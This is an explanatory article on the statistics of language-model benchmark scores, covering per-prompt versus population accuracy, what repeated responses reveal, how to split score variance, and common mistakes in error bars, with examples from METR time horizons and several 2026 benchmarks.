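# Per-prompt accuracy and population accuracy in language-model evaluation: what one response per item measures

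## Items, responses and the three accuracies a benchmark score can refer to

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers put to a language model to measure what it can do. In most benchmarks, the model responds to each item, a marking rule classifies each answer as correct or incorrect, and the score is the share of correct answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers and researchers use them to choose between models.

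A language model produces its answers partly by chance, so it can answer the same question, in the same words, correctly one time and incorrectly the next. A score of 70% might refer to the model's chance of answering one particular question correctly, its average chance over the questions in the test, or its average chance over the much larger set of questions that the test represents. These three accuracies can have quite different values.

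### How a benchmark run produces a score

An item is one question or task together with the rule for scoring it. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, splits a run into a dataset of items, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades the answer. One of its toy items is the question "What is 1 + 1?", with 2 as the target.

The solver first turns the item into a prompt, which is the exact text that the model receives. The prompt often contains more than the question. For a set of mathematics problems, the tutorial's template also instructs the model to solve the problem and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". The model then writes a response, which is one complete answer with any working that precedes it. The scorer finds the "ANSWER:" line and compares its contents with the reference solution. The tutorial uses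 a second call to a language model for this comparison, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 2x+3 and 3+2x. The scorer gives a 1 for a match and a 0 otherwise. A response without the "ANSWER:" line gets a 0 even if its working contains the right solution.

Other kinds of item follow the same pattern. On a multiple-choice item, the scorer only checks a letter. On an agent task, where the model works through many steps with software tools, the response is the whole attempt. In the tutorial's example, the model searches an isolated Linux machine for a hidden string of text, and the scorer checks whether the model's final submission contains it.

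Once every item is marked, the software averages the marks. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) describes this as the usual procedure, with one response per prompt, each checked against the known answer. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that test AI, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the choices behind such a run, including which items to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Changing any of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

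### Why the same prompt can get a right answer and then a wrong one

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It starts from the prompt and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection procedure then picks one, usually by a random draw that follows those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. After the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a tutorial for researchers, describes this loop.

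Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, illustrate the draw with the word "Harry", which a model may follow with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. Training has already fixed the model's probabilities, so only the draw differs between runs.

Each new token depends on the text so far, so a token sampled early in a long answer can affect everything after it. Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem using either similar triangles or coordinates. On 70% of attempts it starts with triangles and gets the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 30% it starts with coordinates, has trouble with the algebra, and gets the right answer only 20% of the time. Its overall chance of a correct response is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A single response is either right or wrong, so a reader can't tell from it that the chance was 0.69.

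*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over output strings. Each call returns one string drawn from that distribution, and the scorer gives each possible string a 1 or a 0. The per-prompt accuracy p_i is the total probability of the strings that earn a 1 for prompt i, which is the probability that a fresh response to that prompt is correct.

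Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p_i as a fixed and generally unknown probability. The outcome can vary between repeated attempts, but p_i stays the same, just as a bent coin's probability of landing heads stays the same from toss to toss. They also point out that p_i measures an item's difficulty for one particular system, and the same item may be much easier for another model.

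The value of p_i depends on more than the model and the question. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, define it for a given prompt, sampling method, resource limit, answer-extraction rule and scorer, and note that changing the limit or the scorer changes the quantity itself. If an evaluator cuts responses off at half their usual length, p_i for the geometry problem above may drop well below 0.69. A scorer that accepts responses without an "ANSWER:" line may raise it. The item's wording also matters, because two phrasings of one question are two prompts, each with its own p_i. For simplicity, we assume from here on that each item has one prompt.

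Evaluators can learn about p_i by collecting repeats, which are further independent responses to the same prompt under the same settings. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this opportunity is unusual. People cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a student who is asked the same question again is influenced by having seen it before. A model that receives the prompt again in a new call has no trace of its first attempt.

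### Averages over items

An evaluation has n items, and the evaluator collects K responses to each, so a full run yields n × K marks. Many evaluations use K = 1. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, uses K = 3 for its main results, except on items where technical errors left fewer usable attempts. It treats the share of correct responses on item i as an estimate of p_i. With three marks the estimate is coarse, because the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

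Benchmark accuracy is the average of p_i over the fixed items of one benchmark:

benchmark accuracy = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

Population accuracy, written μ (the Greek letter mu), is the average of per-prompt accuracy over the item population, the wider set of items that the benchmark's items stand for:

μ = E[p]

Here E means the average over items, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, call this quantity generalized accuracy. The population is usually hypothetical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, most of which nobody has written down.

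Suppose an evaluator has a bank of 10,000 school mathematics questions, picks five at random, and collects one response to each. The middle column below shows the true per-prompt accuracies, which the evaluator cannot see, and the right-hand column shows the marks from one run.

| Item | Per-prompt accuracy (p_i) | Mark in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding two fractions | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2. Converting units of speed | 0.80 | 1 |
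| 3. A two-step word problem | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4. Counting seating arrangements | 0.30 | 1 |
| 5. A geometry problem with a misleading diagram | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Suppose also that the average of p_i over all 10,000 questions in the bank is 0.48. Then the score is 0.60, the benchmark accuracy is 0.55 and the population accuracy is 0.48.

The score differs from the benchmark accuracy because the responses vary by chance. The model failed the word problem, which it usually solves, and solved the seating problem, which it usually gets wrong. On another run it might miss the unit conversion, solve the word problem and miss the last two items, for a score of 0.40, with every p_i unchanged. No run of these five items with one response each can produce a score of 0.55, since five marks always average to a multiple of 0.2.

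The gap between 0.55 and 0.48 is due to chance in the choice of items. These five happen to be somewhat easier for this model than the bank as a whole, and another five might be harder. With enough responses to the same five questions, the score would settle near 0.55, but no number of responses would remove the 0.07 gap to the population accuracy.

The variance measures this kind of scatter as the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. A single mark on a prompt with accuracy p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the word problem, 0.09 for the geometry problem, and zero for a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The average of p(1 − p) over items is the within-item variance. The p_i also vary across items, from 0.10 to 0.95 in the table, and their variance is the between-item variance, Var(p).

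The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the score. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over repetitions of the whole measurement. If the evaluator ran the same five items repeatedly, with one fresh response to each, the scores would scatter around 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is large because each score averages only five marks. But "the whole measurement" could also include the choice of items. If the evaluator drew five new questions from the bank each time, the scores would scatter more widely, around 0.48. A standard error is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says what would stay the same in a repetition.

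### Which question each accuracy answers

Someone with a single question wants to know whether the model will answer it correctly. An accountant about to rely on one answer about a client's tax position is in this situation, and so is an engineer who will run the same prompt thousands of times inside a product. Both need p_i for their own prompt, although p_i doesn't determine whether the next response will be correct unless it is 0 or 1.

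Benchmark accuracy measures how well a model does on a particular test. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, takes it as the target when the benchmark itself is of interest. Ye's examples are reporting a result on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang adds the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public. A learner who can answer every published question will pass, however they would handle other questions.

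Population accuracy measures how well a model does on questions like those in the benchmark. Ye treats it as the target when the problems represent a population of tasks. Most people who use a benchmark to choose a model probably want this accuracy, because they will ask the model questions that are not on the test. Which questions count as similar depends on how the benchmark's items were chosen, and the score gives no information about that.

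An example from Milletarì and Kundu shows how much the three accuracies can differ even when nothing has to be estimated. A population consists of two tasks. The first comes up 75% of the time, and an agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The second comes up 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. Population accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Benchmark accuracy is 0.50 if the benchmark includes each task once, because the rare, easy task then gets as much weight as the common, hard one. The 0.35 correctly describes the agent's long-run success across the whole stream of tasks, but the agent's chance of success on any given task is either 0.2 or 0.8, so a user who reads 0.35 as the chance that the agent will complete the task at hand will be wrong.

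## Why one response per item cannot separate the two accuracies

A model with an average accuracy of 0.35 may have a 0.2 chance of success on some tasks and a 0.8 chance on others. With one response per item, an evaluator can't detect this difference however many items they add, because the distribution of marks depends on the per-prompt accuracies only through their average.

### Two models with the same marks

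Model A always solves 60% of the items in the population (p_i = 1) and never solves the other 40% (p_i = 0). Model B has p_i = 0.6 on every item. Both have a population accuracy of 0.6, but a user of model A who has checked one answer to a prompt knows whether later answers to it will be correct, and gains nothing by asking again after a failure. A user of model B can't rely on any prompt, even one that worked before, but a second try often succeeds after a failure.

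Suppose an evaluator picks an item at random and collects one response. With model A, the item has a 0.6 chance of being solvable, in which case the mark is certain to be 1. With model B, the mark has a 0.6 chance of being 1 whichever item comes up. When the evaluator picks a new item, the same probabilities apply, independently of the first mark. Any sequence of marks therefore has the same probability under both models. For example, the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The number of correct answers on n items follows a binomial distribution with mean 0.6n under either model.

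Every statistical method works from the marks, so if the marks have the same distribution under both models, the method's output does too. An evaluator trying to work out which model produced the marks can then only guess. A million items would give a very precise estimate of the 0.6 but would not improve that guess.

The same result holds for averages other than 0.6 and for distributions less extreme than model A's. Suppose p_i varies across the population in any way, with average μ. The chance that a randomly chosen item produces a 1 is the average of p_i over the population, E[p] = μ. A single response to that item is therefore a 0/1 draw with probability μ of being 1, and its variance is μ(1 − μ) however the p_i are spread.

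A single mark has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under both models, so the scatter of the marks cannot reveal model B's unreliability. The variance comes entirely from the choice of item in model A and entirely from the response in model B. The between-item and within-item variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), so the total is the same however it is split between them.

Very high and very low scores do constrain p_i. If a model's population accuracy is 0.99, p_i can be 0.5 or less on at most 2% of items, because a larger share would lower the average by more than one percentage point. At a population accuracy of exactly 1, essentially every p_i is 1. Scores in the middle of the range, where benchmarks are most useful for comparing models, constrain p_i much less.

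Information about the items also helps, but only partly. Suppose the evaluator knows each item's topic, and the model gets 90% of the algebra questions right and 30% of the geometry questions. The evaluator can then tell from single responses that p_i differs between topics, but not whether it varies within geometry. The model may always solve the same 30% of the geometry questions and never solve the others, or it may have a 30% chance on each of them.

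### What a second response adds

If the evaluator collects two independent responses to each item, the two models come apart at once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt accuracy | 1 on 60% of items, 0 on 40% | 0.6 on every item |
| One response: chance that it is correct | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two responses: both correct | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Two responses: both incorrect | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Two responses: one of each | 0 | 0.48 |

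Model A's two responses always agree, while model B's agree 52% of the time. Ten items are enough to tell the models apart with some confidence, because the chance that model B's two responses agree on all ten is 0.52^10, or about 1 in 700.

On a prompt with accuracy p, the first of two responses is correct and the second incorrect with probability p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the two responses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected disagreement rate across items is therefore 2E[p(1 − p)], which is twice the within-item variance. An evaluator can estimate that variance as half the share of items on which two responses disagree, without knowing any single p_i. With more than two responses per item, the same rule applies to the share of disagreeing pairs.

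*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives a version of this reasoning with coins. Suppose each of a large number of coins is tossed twice, and head-head, head-tail, tail-head and tail-tail each make up about a quarter of the results. The average coin must then be close to fair. If the coins differed much from one another, matching pairs would outnumber mixed ones, since a coin with probability p of heads gives a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. So nearly all of the coins must be close to fair. Taken alone, a coin that landed heads twice suggests a p of 1, but given the results for the other coins, its p is probably near 1/2 and it landed heads twice by luck. Similarly, an item that model B answers correctly twice still has a per-prompt accuracy of 0.6.

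Real models fall between A and B. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models write formal specifications for programming problems, one model attempted all 581 problems three times and scored 0.578, 0.559 and 0.566. It solved only 202 problems (34.8%) on all three attempts, and 439 (75.6%) on at least one. The overall score was stable because gains on some problems cancelled losses on others. With the same average score, an all-or-nothing model like A would have solved about 57% of problems by both measures, and a model like B about 18% and 92%.

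These counts also give the disagreement rate. The model had mixed results on 439 − 202 = 237 problems. When three responses are mixed, two of the three pairs disagree, so the rate is 237/581 × 2/3, or about 0.27. Half of that, 0.136, is the estimated within-item variance. The variance of a single mark at this accuracy is about 0.245. So a little over half of the variance came from the model's inconsistency on a given problem, and the rest from differences between problems.

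Models can also differ in how consistently they fail the same items. In *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025), models had to work out where a sequence of moves would leave an agent in a small grid world. Llama-4-Scout was right on 54.9% of single attempts, and on 69.1% of items at least once in three attempts. For gpt-5.4 the figures were 81.2% and 93.4%. Llama-4-Scout therefore failed 45.1% of attempts and failed 30.9% of items all three times, so about two-thirds of its failures were on items it never solved. For gpt-5.4 the share was about a third (6.6 out of 18.8). The single-attempt scores show that gpt-5.4 was more accurate, but not that its failures were also less consistent.

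More repeats show more of the range. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. They argue that per-attempt success rates mix up tasks a model can't solve with tasks it solves unreliably, and they separated the two by giving each model 32 attempts at every task. On a set of 100 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42% of attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once. About three-quarters of its failed attempts were on tasks it could sometimes solve.

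The same model attempted two tasks from a harder set 32 times each, and succeeded once on the first and never on the second. With only one response per task, it would almost always have scored zero on both. Even 32 attempts leave some doubt about whether the model can solve the second task, because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row about one time in five.

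### How much K responses can identify

Two responses per item are enough to estimate how much the p_i vary, but not to recover their full distribution. For example, two more invented models, C and D, both have a population accuracy of 0.6 and a between-item variance of 0.04. Model C has p_i = 0.4 on half of the items and 0.8 on the other half. Model D has p_i = 0.5 on 80% of the items and 1 on the remaining 20%. With two responses per item, both models get two correct on 40% of items, one correct on 40% and none correct on 20%. The evaluator therefore can't tell them apart, even though only model D has items that it never gets wrong.

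A third response separates them:

| Correct responses out of three | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 30% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 30% |
| 0 | 11.2% | 10% |

A third response per item makes it possible to distinguish the models, but the differences are small, so an evaluator would need several hundred items to detect them reliably.

The general rule uses the moments of the distribution of p_i. The k-th moment is E[p^k], the average of p_i raised to the power k, and it equals the chance that k fresh responses to a randomly chosen item are all correct. The first moment is μ. The second moment, together with μ, gives the between-item variance, since Var(p) = E[p²] − μ². If the evaluator collects K responses per item, the chance of exactly k correct ones is

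C(K, k) × E[p^k (1 − p)^(K−k)]

where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of K. Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of p up to p^K and no higher. The probabilities of all the possible counts are therefore fixed by the first K moments. Two models that share those moments produce identical data, even if their distributions differ in every other way. Models A and B share one moment, and models C and D share two.

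Tian and colleagues estimate the k-th moment by taking every possible group of k responses to an item, finding the share of groups in which all k are correct, and averaging these shares over items. If a model gets three out of four responses right on an item, both responses are correct in three of the six possible pairs, so the item's share for the second moment is 0.5. The estimate is unbiased for every k up to K. They then look for a distribution of p_i whose moments are close to these estimates.

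With few responses per item, a plot of each item's observed share of correct responses gives a badly misleading picture of the distribution of p_i. The plot mixes real differences between items with luck in the responses, so it tends to look too spread out. If model B gave four responses per item, about 13% of its items would have all four correct and almost 3% would have none correct, although every item has the same p_i of 0.6.

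Researchers measure the error of such an estimate with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must be moved along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn one distribution into another. Models A and B are 0.48 apart by this measure. One response per item cannot distinguish them, so any estimate must be at least 0.24 away from one of them. Tian and colleagues extend this argument to K responses per item. For any method, there is some distribution of p_i on which its expected error is more than 1/(4K), even with unlimited items. This bound is 0.125 for two responses per item and 0.025 for ten.

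The error in the plot of observed shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With enough items, the method of Tian and colleagues reduces the error to the order of 1/K, which is the best possible rate. But its error bound also includes a term that grows like 3^K and shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. For 500 items with four responses each, the bound is far above 1, the largest possible error, so it provides no useful guarantee. The method still performed well on the real data the researchers tried, which included election results and sports statistics.

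Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied a more standard approach, which picks the distribution of p_i that makes the observed counts most probable. They proved that its error shrinks at the best possible rate when K is small compared with the logarithm of the number of items, and over a wide range of larger K. They also note that many different distributions can fit the counts equally well. An evaluator with a few hundred items and a handful of repeats can therefore report the mean and between-item variance much more safely than a detailed histogram of p_i.

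### The same ambiguity in tests of people

Vinayak and colleagues trace the recovery problem to the psychologist Frederic Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to estimate the distribution of ability in a large group of people who had each answered only a few questions. Psychologists also had to decide what a response probability means when a person answers a question only once.

In item response theory, the standard statistical theory of educational tests, each item has a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, distinguished two interpretations of this probability. Under the "stochastic subject" interpretation, an individual's answer is random, and the probability is that individual's chance of answering correctly. Under the random sampling interpretation, it is the proportion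 of people with the same ability who answer correctly.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the difference with an imaginary test-taker, John, who has a 0.7 probability of answering an arithmetic item correctly. On the stochastic subject interpretation, John himself has a 70% chance of answering correctly. On the random sampling interpretation, 70% of people at John's level are certain to get the item right and the other 30% are certain to get it wrong. These interpretations correspond to models B and A, respectively, except that here the item is fixed and the people vary.

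The founding texts left both interpretations open. In *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter of Lord and Melvin Novick's textbook on mental test scores, Birnbaum (1968) defines response probabilities "in a persons or in a persons-by-replications space". The random sampling interpretation needs no claim about what would happen if the same person answered again. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, it is probably the more widely accepted today, and Holland's analysis suggests that it may be the sounder basis for statistical inference.

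Anyone making claims about individuals must also assume that the probabilities within a person match the proportions between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the rest of the theory and that nobody can test it on human subjects. They call the connection "little more than an article of faith".

The same problem appears in classical test theory, which divides a person's score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test with no memory of earlier ones. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Chen and colleagues explain that one administration of a test is not enough to separate true score from error without additional assumptions. Methods such as splitting the test into halves treat different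 items as repeated measurements of the same ability. That can work for a person's overall ability, but it gives no second measurement of the same person on the same item.

Lord and Novick dealt with the problem by imagining the repetitions. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, discuss Lord and Novick's example, which came from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, brainwashes him so that his next answer will be independent of his earlier ones, and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure of his opinion, so his answers vary, and after many rounds the proportion of favourable answers gives his probability of answering favourably.

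An evaluator can carry out this experiment on a language model by calling it again, provided that the software around the model doesn't store earlier conversations or return a saved answer. The evaluator can then measure what psychologists had to assume. Evaluators of language models can therefore usually choose to collect more than one answer per question, while people who test humans have little choice but to work with one.

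### METR's time horizons

Readers of METR's time horizons face the choice between models A and B in practice. METR is a research organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the agent on every task, normally six times, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

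A 2-hour horizon could mean that the agent can do half of all 2-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. METR says the truth is "somewhere in between". For example, an agent built on GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

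With six runs per task, these proportions limit the possible disagreement rate. A task with one success or one failure in six has 5 disagreeing pairs of runs out of 15, and a task with three of each has 9. If a third of the tasks are mixed, the overall rate is between about 0.11 and 0.20. The rate would be close to 0.5 if the agent had a 50% chance on every task. So at least 60% of the variance in a single mark comes from differences between tasks, and this agent was closer to model A than to model B.

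However, six runs can't show that an agent always succeeds. A task with a true success probability of 0.9 has a 53% chance of producing six successes in a row, so some tasks in the "always" group probably have a p_i below 1.

The spread of p_i also caused a dispute over METR's 80% horizons. The blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's data with an item response model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%.

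The two definitions give the same answer at 50%, where harder and easier tasks balance out, but not at 80%. Suppose an agent has a 0.80 chance of success on an average task of some length. In a logistic model, a somewhat harder task might lower that chance to 0.35, while a task easier by the same amount could raise it only to 0.97, because a probability can't exceed 1. The average over the three tasks is 0.71. The evaluator would have to use shorter tasks to get an average of 0.80, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one.

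By the post's calculation, the gap is about a factor of ten or more. METR had reported an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For the same model, the post's author calculated a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. The author originally concluded that METR was computing something close to the typical horizon and so greatly overstated what the agents could do at 80% reliability.

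A METR researcher replied in the comments that the method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results of all runs on all tasks, so the curve near one hour reflects all one-hour tasks, both easy and hard. This seems right, because a curve fitted only to task length estimates the average of p_i at each length, which is the population accuracy for tasks of that length. One run per task is enough to estimate that average. The typical horizon is harder to estimate because it depends on how the p_i are spread around the average. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but still doubted that METR's figure exactly matches the marginal one.

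Researchers who agree on the definition can still get different numbers. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the METR researcher compared METR's own 80% horizon, which was 42 minutes, with the post's estimates of about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR had built a model that also uses the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the post had overestimated the spread in difficulty. METR has only a rough guess of the human time for some tasks, and errors in those guesses make tasks of the same recorded length look more different than they are. Repeating the runs would not fix this, because the error is in the human times.

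METR's 80% horizon isn't independent of its 50% horizon because the logistic curve has only two parameters, as one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors explained in a January 2026 post on the method's limitations. If an agent gets better at tasks it rarely completes, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at anything. The author described the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks.

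## Error bars for a fixed benchmark and for the item population

An error bar shows how far chance could plausibly have moved a score from the accuracy it estimates. A benchmark score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or population accuracy, and chance affects these two estimates differently, so each needs its own error bar. On one set of programming problems, the error bar for population accuracy was typically about four times as wide as the one for benchmark accuracy.

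### How the variance of a score splits in two

Suppose an evaluator picks n items independently from the item population and collects K responses to each. The score is the share of correct responses to each item, averaged over the n items.

For a fixed item i, only the responses vary. One mark has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the average of K independent marks has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. The item is also chosen at random, and p_i varies across items with variance Var(p). By the law of total variance, the variance of one item's share of correct responses is the variance of p_i across items plus the average variance within an item, or Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K.

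Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n:

Var(score) = Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

The numerators are the between-item and within-item variances. As before, they add up to μ(1 − μ), so the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/n when K = 1.

Miller brought this decomposition to language-model evaluation in 2024, but it is much older in statistics. It underlies the analysis of variance and generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that studies how scores would change with other questions or on other occasions.

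The target determines which terms belong in the error bar. If the target is population accuracy, repeating the measurement would use new items as well as new responses, so both terms count. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the items stay the same and only the responses change, so only the second term counts. Extra responses shrink the second term towards zero, but only extra items reduce the first.

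With one response per item, the evaluator can calculate the population error bar from the score s alone, as √(s(1 − s)/n). The benchmark error bar requires the within-item variance, but single marks contain no information about how μ(1 − μ) splits into within-item and between-item variance. Model A, which always solves 60% of items and never solves the rest, would get the same score every time on a fixed set of 198 items, so its standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero. For model B, which has a 0.6 chance of solving each item, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator who sees a score of 60% from one run knows only that the benchmark standard error is between these two values. To narrow the range, they would have to assume something about the p_i, for example that they are spread as widely as those of a similar model tested repeatedly.

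The same limit appears in studies of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much scores change when the prompts change, using several altered versions of each item but only one response to each version. This design separates differences between items from differences within an item, but it can't separate the effect of wording within an item from random variation in the responses.

### An example with 198 items

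GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. Suppose a model's per-prompt accuracies on items like these are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then μ is 0.5, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6, which add up to the total variance, μ(1 − μ) = 0.25. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. The last column gives the values obtained by wrongly treating all nK marks as independent.

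| Responses per item (K) | Population accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | All marks treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, and the procedure that produces it should capture the target in 95% of repetitions. If the model scores 50% with ten responses per item, the interval for benchmark accuracy runs from 48.2% to 51.8%, and the interval for population accuracy runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. Both are correct, because the evaluator knows how the model does on these 198 questions much more precisely than how it would do on another 198 of the same kind.

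The gap between the two intervals can be much larger in practice, because real per-prompt accuracies are often closer to 0 or 1 than an even spread would be. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode and collected five solutions per problem from each model. On average, a model's five solutions all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a between-item variance of 0.188 and a within-item variance of 0.055. Its 95% interval was 4.1 points wide from end to end for benchmark accuracy and 18.2 points wide for population accuracy.

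The sampling temperature was a fairly low 0.3. A higher one would probably have made the models less consistent on each problem. The between-item share of score variance was also large, at 85–92%, in *L2-Bench* (2026), which applies Miller's method to three responses on each of 1,000 language-teaching tasks.

### Three common mistakes

Ten responses to each of 198 items give 1,980 marks, but the marks aren't independent draws from the population, because ten responses to one hard question are all likely to be wrong. Putting all the marks into the formula for independent observations gives a standard error of 1.1 points for population accuracy, half the correct figure of 2.2. Miller warns against pooling the marks for this reason.

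The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of a single mark's variance that comes from differences between items. Pooling makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ). In the example, ρ is 1/3 and K is 10, so the factor is 2. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the median ρ was 0.74. With five responses per problem, the formula gives a factor of 1.99, and they measured a median of 2.05.

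The pooled 95% interval is half as wide as it should be for population accuracy. In simulated data matched to three of the models, it contained the population accuracy only 60–72% of the time. For benchmark accuracy, the pooled interval was a median of 1.96 times as wide as it should be, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as chance variation in the responses.

Correct intervals also make a ranking look much less certain. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models in their 16-model ranking, allowing for the choice of problems. At the 95% level, they could not tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 pairs, including those in the top three.

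A second mistake is to report the standard deviation of scores across several runs of the benchmark as the uncertainty about the model's ability. Every run uses the same items, so the spread between runs does not reflect uncertainty from the choice of items. In the example, single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.9 points. Both figures measure uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. For population accuracy, the choice of items would leave a standard error of 2.1 points even after unlimited reruns.

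Wang illustrates the problem with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would give the same scores, but that doesn't prove the second model is better. If each model has an even chance of answering a newly drawn question correctly, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a difference of 2 is well within the variation expected from the choice of questions.

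Wang finds the same gap in training curves, which developers plot by testing a model on one set of questions at many points during training. If one model's curve stays above another's, the difference is probably real for those questions, but a new set of questions could reverse it. Wang also criticises the error figures published with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because they measure only the randomness in the model's responses.

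The three Verus-SpecGym runs show how large this mistake can be. Their scores, all on the same 581 problems, have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, which suggests a standard error of 0.6 points for their average. But the estimated variances, 0.136 within items and about 0.109 between them, give a standard error of 1.6 points for population accuracy. The 0.6 figure is also too low for benchmark accuracy, for which the item-level marks give 0.9. Three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. Wang recommends estimating the response variance from the marks on each item, which uses the same data far more efficiently.

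The third mistake is to use the usual formula, √(s(1 − s)/n), when the target is the fixed benchmark. With one response per item, the formula gives 3.6 points in the example, while the correct figure is 2.9. The gap grows if the evaluator repeats the items and bases the error bar on the spread of the item averages. With ten responses per item, this method gives 2.2 points, while the correct figure is 0.9. The resulting interval is too wide, so it contains the benchmark accuracy more often than its stated confidence level, and the evaluator may miss real differences. For example, a company checking whether an update made its model worse on a fixed set of 198 regulatory questions could overlook a drop that its data were precise enough to show.

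### Estimating the two variances from a table of marks

An evaluator who has K marks for each of n items can arrange them in a table with one row per item and one column per response.

1. For each row, calculate the share of correct responses, written p̂_i.
2. For each row, calculate p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) and multiply it by K/(K − 1). The average over rows estimates the within-item variance.
3. Calculate the variance of the p̂_i across rows, and subtract the within-item variance divided by K. The result estimates the between-item variance.

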